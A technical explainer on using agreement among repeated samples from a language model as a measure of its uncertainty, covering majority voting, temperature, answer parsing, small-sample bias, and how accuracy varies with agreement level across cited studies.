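# Agreement among sampled answers as a measure of a language model's uncertainty, and when extra samples help

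## What agreement among samples can tell you

Agreement among samples can be used to estimate how unsure a language model is about its answer. A user asks the model the same question several times, with identical wording and settings, and counts how many responses end in the same answer. If nearly all of them do, users usually infer that the model is confident, and if the answers scatter, that it is close to guessing. The method requires neither an answer key nor access to the model's internals, so it suits commercial models that return only text. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) recommend a closely related method for these reasons in *When Models Hesitate*, but caution that a stable answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

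### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response is complete.

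A setting called temperature changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 keep those values at temperature 1, but change to about 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5, and to about 0.60 and 0.40 at 2. The lower the temperature, the more often the most likely token is drawn. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches one. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it returns the same text every time.

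A sample is one complete response from this process, for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Samples can diverge early because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give the example of a problem about the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two samples from the same model reached the correct answer, 25, by different methods. In one, the model subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in the other it placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

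Many different texts can end in the same answer. The probability that the model answers 25 is the total probability of all the texts that end in 25. The answer distribution consists of these probabilities, one for each possible answer. We can't compute it directly for all but very short responses, because there are too many possible texts, but we can estimate it by drawing samples and counting their final answers.

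### A vote of six, three and one

Suppose ten samples for one question give answer A six times, answer B three times and answer C once. A majority vote returns the leading answer, A, and would still do so if A had less than half the votes, as in a split of four, three and three. The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give the leading answer, here 6/10 or 0.6. The margin is the leading answer's share minus the runner-up's, here 0.6 minus 0.3, or 0.3.

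The 0.6 estimates how often the model would give A if someone asked again. It is not the probability that A is right, because the count contains no information about which answer is right. The votes would split 6-3-1 even if B were right. The value of voting does depend on the right answer. If A is right, the vote gives the user the right answer, while a single response does so about six times in ten. The vote fails if B is right, though a single response still succeeds about three times in ten. More samples would give a better estimate of the split and might change the leading answer in a close contest, but they would not provide outside evidence about whether the new leader is better than the old one.

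### From better answers to a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning to raise accuracy. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They drew 40 samples per question instead of the single greedy response, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

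They also tried giving more weight to responses to which the model assigned higher probability. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than simply counting how often each answer came up, because the model's probabilities for its responses were close together and hardly separated good solutions from bad ones.

The usual intuition for why voting helps, given in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a hard problem often has several lines of reasoning that lead to its correct answer, while faulty lines tend to lead to different wrong answers. If so, agreement is evidence of correctness. This is an empirical assumption about how models go wrong, and it is plausible for arithmetic slips, which can produce many different answers, but much less so for mistakes with a common cause.

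Researchers other than Wang and colleagues were mostly the ones who turned the vote count into a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists their uses of it: passing a question from a cheap model to an expensive one, deciding how many samples to draw, and withholding an answer when agreement is low. Ding treats these as later reuses of a method meant for accuracy. That fairly describes the method's emphasis, but the idea was already in the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. In a side experiment, they noticed that accuracy was higher on questions with higher agreement, and they proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

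The term "self-consistency" has come to mean several things. Wang and colleagues use it for the procedure of sampling and voting. Ding, and Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use it for the agreement share, a number between 0 and 1. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), use it for the probability that two differently built prompts for one question get the same answer. A claim that self-consistency improves results is therefore about majority voting, while a claim that it was high on some question is about agreement. Majority voting can improve a model's results even when its agreement shares are a poor guide to its errors.

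### Stability, uncertainty and correctness

An agreement share measures stability, the tendency of a model to give the same answer when sampled again. People usually want to use it to judge something else, such as how unsure the model is (how far its training has left the question open) or whether the answer is right.

A model's samples can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose someone wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no further instructions, and none of the 20 responses was right. The short distance apparently prompts the stock advice to walk. Because there were only two options, this result implies an agreement share at or near 1.0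 for walking. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that recurs in every sample a self-consistent error.

For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Opper ran a 50-metre version of the puzzle ten times on each model. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of its ten runs, so a majority vote would have returned "drive" with an agreement share of 0.7. Someone judging only by the two vote counts would have trusted the unanimous wrong answer more than GPT-5's correct majority answer.

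Stability also depends on the prompt, and a model can be consistently right with one prompt and consistently wrong with another. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 samples when the prompt contained only a short reasoning framework that made it set out the situation and the task before answering. With the same framework inside a longer prompt like those companies use in products, it was right in 0 of 20 samples. With another long prompt, it was right in 6 of 20. The first two results are equally stable, so stability alone can't show which answer is correct.

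The difference between stability and uncertainty is harder to see, because uncertainty can't be measured directly. The simplest evidence for the difference is that raising the temperature spreads out the answers without changing what the model has learned. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. All the samples for a question fell into a single group of similar responses on 62% of questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 38% at temperature 1.5. Judged by agreement, the same model would look much more certain at the lower setting.

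Training can also change how stable a model's answers are. Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The samples for a question formed a single group on 1.0% of questions before that training and on 28.5% after it. The training probably narrowed the range of what the model writes, whether or not the model has good grounds for its answer. It is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to a quarter of the questions.

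Disagreement is also ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a model's answers will vary both when it has learned a fact but can't produce it reliably and when it has nothing to go on. They tested 16 models by changing the form of the prompt, rather than resampling a fixed one, and concluded that existing methods for catching false statements "detect consistency, not correctness". One of their examples is a medical question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the order of the options, Llama3-8B changed its choice, while the instruction-trained version chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. An ordinary benchmark would have marked both models wrong without recording this difference.

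The agreement share can still be useful. Across many questions, answers with high agreement can be correct more often than those with low agreement, even though high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any one question.

### Two ways a confidence score can be good

A score is good at ranking if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The common measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Del and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Ties count as half.

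Suppose a model gives two right answers with agreement shares of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher share in three of the four right-wrong pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75.

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. Del and colleagues tested three models that reason at length before answering, with eight samples per question. Averaged across the models, the agreement share scored about 0.79 on mathematics and 0.71 on humanities subjects. This is well above chance, but too low for agreement to filter out wrong answers reliably.

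In Liu's results, ten samples at temperature 1 all fell into one group on 40% of TruthfulQA questions. Scores based on disagreement had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on those questions, because every question had the same score and the tie rule therefore applied to every pair. A score computed from the token probabilities inside the responses reached 0.603 on the same questions. That is weak, but it means the model's probabilities still contained some information about its uncertainty even when its sampled answers all agreed.

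A score is calibrated if its values can serve as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If a model is right on 70% of questions, a score of 0.7 for every question is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every agreement share in the four-question example would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but destroy any calibration the shares had.

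In real data, too, scores that rank answers almost equally well can differ greatly in calibration. Ding tested confidence scores for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The agreement share had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A score that combined the rankings from several signals had a correlation of 0.30. But the average gap between score and observed accuracy was 0.30 for the agreement share and 0.13 for the combined score. With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

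A raw agreement share is likely to be poorly calibrated. It moves in coarse steps, so with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1.0. On a four-option question it can never fall below 0.25, however badly the model is guessing, but it can fall close to zero when the answer may be any whole number up to 999. A model may also repeat itself more than its accuracy warrants. In Ding's main experiment, with 50 samples per question, the larger gpt-4.1 had an average agreement share of 0.89 on GPQA Diamond, while its majority vote was right 48% of the time. Del and colleagues evaluate the agreement share on ranking alone, partly because of its coarse steps.

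A ranking is enough for someone who can have a specialist check the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers, because they can send off the questions with the lowest agreement. Someone who wants to know the probability that A is right in the 6-3-1 vote needs calibration. They have to gather questions with known answers, sample the same model on them at the same settings, and measure how often the leading answer was correct when its share was about 0.6.

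## Drawing the samples and counting agreement

Two agreement shares are comparable only if the same procedure produced both, from the prompt and settings to the calculation of the final number from the votes. A careless choice at almost any step can change the vote even if the model stays the same.

### Prompt, temperature and number of samples

The prompt has to be identical for every sample, including any hidden instructions and the order of the answer options, because reordering the options can change the answer by itself. Each sample should also start from a fresh conversation. If the model sees its earlier answers, it can repeat them, and the samples will agree more than they should. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) drew each of its ten samples with a separate request because completions requested together, though faster, might have been more alike.

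The temperature largely determines how much the samples disagree. Suppose an answer is a single token and the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probability of A rises to 0.78, at 0.25 it rises to 0.94, and near zero every sample is A. Every sample would also be A if its probability had started at 0.99, so agreement at temperature zero can't distinguish a narrow preference from a firm one.

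A very high temperature has the opposite effect, because it pushes all the probabilities towards equality. An answer with a probability of 0.99, against two rivals at 0.005 each, falls to 0.59 at temperature 5. Most of the resulting disagreement comes from the temperature setting. The problem is worse in longer responses, where one bad token can derail the reasoning. A growing number of garbled responses is a warning sign that the temperature is too high. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents and found that at low temperatures the answers to several questions collapsed onto one option, while higher temperatures eased the collapse but produced more invalid responses.

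Many studies sample at a temperature of 0.7, including those by Arana and colleagues and *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) chose it as a reasonable compromise across tasks. There is little evidence for any exact value. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) split 300 questions into a more reliable and a less reliable group using a related signal, based on how uncertainty changes during a model's reasoning. The difference in accuracy between the groups was 23 points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0, which doesn't point to a best setting. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) avoids choosing one temperature by sampling at several. The share of samples that agree then comes from a mixture of answer distributions, so it shouldn't be compared with a share from a single temperature.

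In practice, temperature zero doesn't always give identical responses. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. According to *M-GATE* (2026), responses at temperature zero vary only on the few items where two options are nearly tied. This variation can reveal a near tie, but it can't replace sampling, because a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 would usually still answer A every time.

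Users can't always choose the temperature. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, had to sample OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at its fixed temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Anthropic's model ignores the setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores it, but accepts a value without returning an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice with the temperature set to zero. Both answers were right, but the visible derivations differed token by token, and the reasoning differed in length by about 13%. To test whether the setting works, users can sample answers to a few questions at a low and a high temperature and check whether the spread of answers changes.

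The number of samples varies too, from five per question for Arana and colleagues to 50 in Ding's main experiment. Drawing fewer samples takes less computation, but it gives coarse shares that overstate agreement, as a worked example below shows. Some systems use the votes so far to determine when to stop sampling, instead of fixing the number in advance.

### Turning responses into votes

To count agreement, researchers use a parser, a small program that finds the final answer in each response and discards the rest. Counting identical full responses would make almost every question look uncertain. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0.7 nearly every run produced a new text.

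Most parsers search for a pattern, such as the word that follows "Answer:", and fall back on looser, more error-prone rules if they don't find it. For one of its tasks, *ScopeBench* (2026) takes the first standalone letter from A to F. That works if the model follows the requested format, but a response that opens with "A common view is" could count as a vote for option A. Such errors can create false disagreement, or false agreement if many responses open in the same way.

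Parser failures also vary by model and test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 8% of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on the ARC Challenge science questions and 47% of its responses on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the figures were 0% and 6%. Comparing the two models' agreement shares on MMLU-Pro would therefore partly compare how well they follow formatting instructions.

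*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) measured how much its results depended on a fallback rule for extracting answers. Copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions, and the study compared the majority vote before and after each debate. If the parser found no marked answer, it took the last valid letter in the text. Without that rule, the study could identify both majorities in only 957 of 1,620 cases. In 55 of those 957, removing the rule changed the classification of the debate's effect, for example from no change to a correction.

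The best way to check a parser is to read some responses by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 responses and found that its parser succeeded on 98.7% of them. Among the failures, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were garbage, such as one character repeated endlessly. A response with contradictory answers isn't a clear vote for any of them, and a parser that picks one without flagging the conflict hides this.

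The next step is to merge different forms of the same answer. Arana and colleagues treat 26 and 26.00 as identical, for example. Merging can change which answer wins as well as its share of the responses. If four of ten responses give 25, three give 26 and three give 26.00, counting exact matches returns 25 with a share of 0.4. After merging, 26 wins with a share of 0.6. A user can spot missed merges by listing the distinct answers to the questions with the lowest agreement.

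Merging too much is also a mistake. Izzard and colleagues asked for the natural unit of an ingredient, such as 100 grams, and counted the number and the unit as one answer. Choosing the most common number and the most common unit separately could have produced a combination that the model never gave. Arana and colleagues merged answers much more aggressively for instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. Their parser recorded only whether each response obeyed, so two unrelated sentences counted as agreeing if neither contained a digit. This is a different kind of vote, because the parser's check already identifies a response with a digit as wrong.

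Some responses contain no usable answer. If six of ten responses give A, one gives B and three give nothing usable, the agreement share is 0.6 over all responses but 0.86 over the usable ones. *ScopeBench* keeps unresolved responses in the denominator, while Izzard and colleagues remove them. Either choice is acceptable, but a share of 0.86 is misleading without the number of discarded responses. Removal can also bias the vote, because unusable responses aren't a random selection. In the debate study, the cases that the stricter parser couldn't label were mostly long ones from Qwen models, and long responses may well come from harder questions.

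Izzard and colleagues count refusals and formatting failures separately because the two call for different remedies. Their prompts allow the model to reply "DECLINE" if it can't answer. An item goes to review after five of these replies in a row, or after three responses that break the required format or give an impossible value. Repeated refusals suggest that the model lacks the information, while repeated formatting failures suggest a problem with the prompt that more samples are unlikely to fix.

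Ties also need a rule. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 4.3% to 5.1% of its majority votes ended in a tie, compared with 2.3% to 4.3% when each sample ranked several answers instead of voting for one. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists simpler options: reporting no consensus, drawing more samples, or picking one of the tied answers at random.

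Always choosing the tied option that comes first is convenient but favours option A over option D. The effect is small with many samples. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) used this rule with 50 samples per question, and switching to random choice changed its main result by at most 0.009. Ties are more common with five samples, so the rule matters more. Under either rule, the user should record the tie, because the returned answer appeared no more often than its rival.

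### Four statistics from one vote

The agreement share and the margin both describe the leading answer. For the 6-3-1 vote they are 0.6 and 0.3. Two other common statistics use the counts for all the answers.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is the sum of each answer's share times the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. A 6-3-1 split gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats, where nats are the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. A unanimous vote has zero entropy, and an even split among four answers has ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

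The chance that two samples match is the share of pairs that have the same answer. Ten samples form 45 pairs. The six votes for A form 15 matching pairs, the three for B form three, and the single C forms none, so the match rate is 18/45, or 0.40. Squaring each answer's share of the votes and adding the results gives 0.46, which is too high as an estimate for two new samples because it includes comparisons of a sample with itself.

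The four statistics can disagree about which vote is the most uncertain. All three votes in this table have an agreement share of 0.6:

| Vote | Agreement share | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6-3-1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 6-1-1-1-1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.33 |

The 6-4 split is the most certain of the three by entropy, because only two answers occur, but the least certain by margin, because the runner-up is close behind. Arana and colleagues prefer entropy to the margin because it reflects the whole distribution, which is reasonable for judging how scattered a model's answers are. The margin is more useful for judging whether further samples could change the leading answer. Two more votes for the runner-up would tie a 6-4 split but leave the leader three votes ahead in a 6-1-1-1-1 split.

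### Answers in free text

Exact matching fails if the answers are sentences, because it would count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers. In 2022, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning before computing the entropy. As Ilia and Aziz (2024) describe it in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, a language model trained to recognise implication compares two responses, each together with the question. If each response implies the other, they go into the same group. The original method estimated a group's probability from the probabilities of the texts in it. A later version, which Ilia and Aziz use, counts the samples in each group instead, so it also works with models that return only text.

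The measured agreement depends on how well the judge recognises answers that share a meaning. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that earlier theory assumed a judge recognises every meaning equally well, but the reliability of real judges varies with the form of the answers, such as their length. A question with long answers could therefore appear more uncertain than one with short answers just because the judge missed more matches.

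Newer methods replace these comparisons with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) convert each response into an embedding, group nearby embeddings with a clustering algorithm, and return the response nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with picking a response at random, this raised accuracy by up to 17 points on mathematics and up to four on programming. On news summaries, it gained about one point on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

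These results show that the largest group is a good one to choose an answer from, but they don't show that its size is a good measure of uncertainty. The method chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which compares how close each response is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The score is undefined for a single group, so a procedure that relies on it alone can't detect when all the samples agree and needs a separate check for that case.

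In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) trained a few special tokens that produce an embedding when appended to a response. They sampled ten responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH benchmark and measured how often each method picked a response from the true majority group. Their basic method did so for 94% of questions, compared with 72% when the model chose the most consistent response and 64% for a random choice. Ordinary counting was about as accurate where it was possible, averaging 72.2% on six short-answer benchmarks against 72.3% for the new method. The embeddings are therefore mainly useful for long answers, and require access to the model's internals.

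Even when answers are grouped perfectly, several different ones may all be acceptable. Ilia and Aziz give the example "What is a date?" A model might describe a fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting in different samples, so semantic entropy would be high although no answer was wrong. Yes-or-no questions can have a similar problem. Izzard and colleagues note that persistent disagreement about whether an ingredient is alcohol-free often means that it is a borderline case, such as a lightly fermented product.

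Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the share of samples that a judge considers adequate, whether or not they agree with one another. In their tests on OPT, an older family of models, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison, partly because the judge can reject a wrong answer that appears in every sample, which a count of agreement can't do. However, the method requires a reliable judge for each kind of task.

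### Why small samples overstate agreement

Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options. Each option has a probability of 0.25, so a perfect measurement would give an agreement share of 0.25. Five samples can't give that result, because at least one option must get at least two votes, so the lowest possible share is 0.4.

The average can be worked out exactly. Five samples with four possible answers each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 equally likely sequences. To count those with a 3-2 vote, choose the leading option (four ways), the runner-up (three ways) and the positions of the three leading votes (ten ways), which makes 120. The other patterns work similarly:

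| Vote | Sequences | Agreement share | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4-1 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-2 | 120 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-1-1 | 240 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2-2-1 | 360 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 240 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average agreement share is 508/1,024, or about 0.50, which is twice the true value. The share is 0.6 or more in 424 of the 1,024 sequences, or 41%, so a user who saw three of five samples agree might mistake pure guessing for a real preference. Two answers tie for first place, in the 2-2-1 pattern, 35% of the time.

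The count is too high because the leading answer is chosen after the samples are counted. Some option always gets more than its expected share by chance, and the agreement share is measured on that option. More samples reduce the effect. With ten samples from the same guessing model, the average share falls to 0.42, and only 8% of questions reach 0.6.

In *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, Nowak (2025) proves that for questions with two possible answers, the agreement share overstates consistency on average, and that the error is largest when the model is evenly split. In that case, the error is at most √(1/(2πn)) for n samples, and the average agreement share is about 0.62 with ten samples and 0.54 with 100. The error almost disappears if one answer dominates. At a true share of 0.9, ten samples overstate it by less than 0.0001 on average. The bias therefore mainly affects the uncertain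 questions that users most want to identify.

Entropy is also biased, but in the other direction, because small samples underestimate it. For the model guessing among four options, the true entropy is 1.39 nats, but the average from five samples is only 1.01. *SENECA* (2026) develops a better estimator for small samples, but notes that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general. Unlike the other three statistics, the match rate does not have this bias. Its average over the 1,024 sequences is exactly 0.25, the true chance that two guesses match, although a single five-sample estimate is still very noisy.

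A related problem is that guessing alone produces some agreement, a level called the chance floor. Izzard and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the agreement share p to (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options, so that a share of 1/k becomes zero and a unanimous vote stays at one. A share of 0.6 becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four. For answers with no fixed list of options, it stays at 0.6 because two samples are unlikely to match by accident.

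This corrects for the number of options but not for the number of samples. In the five-sample example, pure guessing still produces an average adjusted score of 0.33. Izzard and colleagues accept an answer once its adjusted score reaches 0.90, and they require at least five usable samples. With five samples, a yes-or-no answer passes only if the vote is unanimous, which would happen one time in 16 if the model guessed evenly. Agreement by chance is higher if the model favours one option when guessing.

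With five samples, the share also moves in steps of 0.2, so it can't distinguish a true share of 0.65 from one of 0.75. Arana and colleagues argue that five samples are enough for the most informative distinction, between complete agreement and any disagreement. Even that distinction is noisy, because an answer with a true share of 0.8 appears in all five samples about 33% of the time, while one with a true share of 0.9 is missing from at least one sample about 41% of the time.

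### Dividing a budget between questions and repeats

To measure a model's average consistency over a whole field, such as tax questions, you have to choose how many questions to test and how many times to sample each one. Testing more questions makes the selection more representative, and sampling each question more times reduces the upward bias in the agreement share. With one sample per question, every agreement share would be 1.0, however many questions there were.

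Nowak analyses this choice for questions with two possible answers. The quantity to estimate is the average probability that a new sample disagrees with the model's most likely answer. For m questions with n independent samples each, Nowak proves that the average squared error of the estimate is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn).

The first term comes from the choice of questions, the second from the bias of small samples and the third from random variation in the votes. If the total budget is B = mn samples, the third term is fixed, and the best compromise between the other two is m = √(πB/8) questions with n = √(8B/π) samples each. With 1,000 samples, this gives about 20 questions with 50 samples each. The bound then limits the typical error to 0.11, compared with 0.25 for 200 questions with five samples each.

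These are worst-case guarantees. The bias term assumes the model is evenly split on every question, and the first term assumes consistency varies between questions as much as possible. If a pilot run shows most votes are nearly unanimous, the bias will be small and fewer repeats may be enough. Nowak also notes that correlated samples would increase the error, and expects questions with more than two answers to follow the same square-root pattern with different constants.

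The split is a poor guide for measuring accuracy, because one sample per question already gives an unbiased estimate of single-sample accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation designed to minimise it. Most of the variation came from differences between questions, so repeats added little. Repeats can still help show how precise an accuracy estimate is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between repeated runs to calculate the margin of error on a programming benchmark. With 1,100 responses per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with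 a median reduction of 31%.

Since the match rate has no upward bias, two samples per question are enough to estimate its average, and the rest of the budget can go to new questions. The square-root split is for users who need the average agreement share instead.

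## How accuracy varies with the level of agreement

To turn an agreement share into a probability of being right, a user has to test the model on questions with known answers. The user can then group the questions into bands by agreement share and tabulate the accuracy of the majority vote in each band.

### Building the table

The labelled questions should come from the intended use, because a table built on school mathematics may not hold for tax questions. The sampling procedure, including the number of samples, also has to match that use. A share of 0.8 means one dissenting answer out of five samples but ten out of 50.

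Researchers should choose the limits of the bands before looking at the accuracies. If they try many limits and keep the one that gives the most accurate top band, they will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck, and the accuracy will drop on new questions. The limits also have to suit the number of samples, because some shares of agreement can't occur with only a few samples.

The accuracy in each band should be that of the majority vote, since that is the answer the user will receive. Each accuracy also needs an interval that shows how precise it is. The Wilson interval works well for small groups. If a share p of the n majority votes in a band are correct, its 95% limits are

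[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 18 correct votes out of 30, the interval runs from 42% to 75%. For 240 out of 400, it narrows to between 55% and 65%. If all 20 votes in a band are correct, the formula still gives a sensible interval, 84% to 100%, while the simpler method of adding and subtracting two standard errors would give an interval with no width.

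Some levels of agreement are much rarer than others, so it takes more questions to collect enough examples of them, and how many more depends on the model. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) sampled nine models five times each on about 750 game scenarios. All five samples agreed in 93% of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 22% for Qwen3-30B. At those rates, collecting 100 questions on which the samples disagree would take about 1,400 questions with the Claude model and about 130 with the Qwen model.

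The last step is to check the table on fresh questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) formed predictions from 47 GPQA Diamond questions, recorded them publicly, and then tested them on the other 151. One prediction was that majority votes in the top agreement band would be right no more than 70% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, they were right on 51% of the 43 fresh questions in that band. Accuracy also doesn't always rise with agreement. Over all 198 questions, Llama-3-8B was less accurate in its top band than in its bottom one.

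### Five samples on mostly easy questions

Arana and colleagues used 130 prompts: 50 word problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions they wrote themselves, each with a rule that a program could check. They sampled five answers to every prompt from each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes 520 prompt-model pairs.

All five samples agreed in 421 pairs, and the majority vote was wrong in 40 of them, or 9.5%. In the other 99 pairs, at least one sample differed, and the majority vote was wrong in 61, or 61.6%. The Wilson intervals for these error rates are 7% to 13% and 52% to 71%. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because the formula assumes independent questions and four models answered the same 130 prompts.

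The 99 split votes include both 4-1 votes and wider splits. Arana and colleagues don't give separate error rates for these, but another of their experiments makes it possible to estimate them. In that experiment, the system answered only if the entropy of the vote was below a chosen limit. A 4-1 vote has an entropy of just over 0.50 nats and a 3-2 vote has 0.67, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 lets in the 4-1 votes and nothing else. When they did this, the share of pairs answered rose from 81.0% to 94.2%, and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 84.2%. Those percentages imply roughly the following table:

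| Vote | Pairs | Majority vote correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 421 | 90.5% | 87–93% |
| 4-1 | about 69 | about 45% | 34–58% |
| Wider split | about 30 | about 20% | 10–41% |

Accuracy was much lower when one of the five answers differed from the rest than when all five agreed. But the intervals for the two lower rows overlap, so there is too little data to show how much worse accuracy was for wider splits.

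How well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones varied widely by task. The AUROC was 0.963 for the handwritten instructions, 0.680 for the word problems and 0.656 for the multiple-choice questions. The instructions are a special case because their votes already included a check of correctness. The figure for word problems is based on only 12 errors in 200 pairs, as the models got 88% to 100% of the problems right.

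The instructions also account for much of the gap between 9.5% and 61.6%. The accuracies by task imply 30 errors on the instructions and 71 on the word problems and multiple-choice questions. With an AUROC of 0.963, at most two of the 30 can have been unanimous, because a unanimous wrong vote has at least as much agreement as any right one. Therefore at least 28 of the 61 errors among the split votes were on the instructions, and at least 38 of the 40 unanimous errors were on the other two tasks. Those 38 are more than half of the models' wrong answers on the two tasks.

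### Moving the limits

The intermediate band has no standard limits. Arana and colleagues separate unanimous votes from all others. Ding counts agreement of at least 0.8 as high, and Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted an answer at 0.75. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* sorts votes by agreement and divides them into fifths. Ding would count a four-to-one vote as high agreement, while Arana and colleagues would place it among the uncertain votes.

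The cutoff for high agreement can change the reported accuracies considerably. If only unanimous votes count as high agreement in the data from Arana and colleagues, the high band is 90.5% correct and the rest are 38% correct. If 4-1 votes also count, the high band falls to 84% and the rest to about 20%. Accuracy falls in both bands, although no answer has changed, because the 4-1 votes are less accurate than the unanimous votes but more accurate than the remaining ones. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. Because of it, two studies can report different accuracies for "high agreement" even if their models behave identically.

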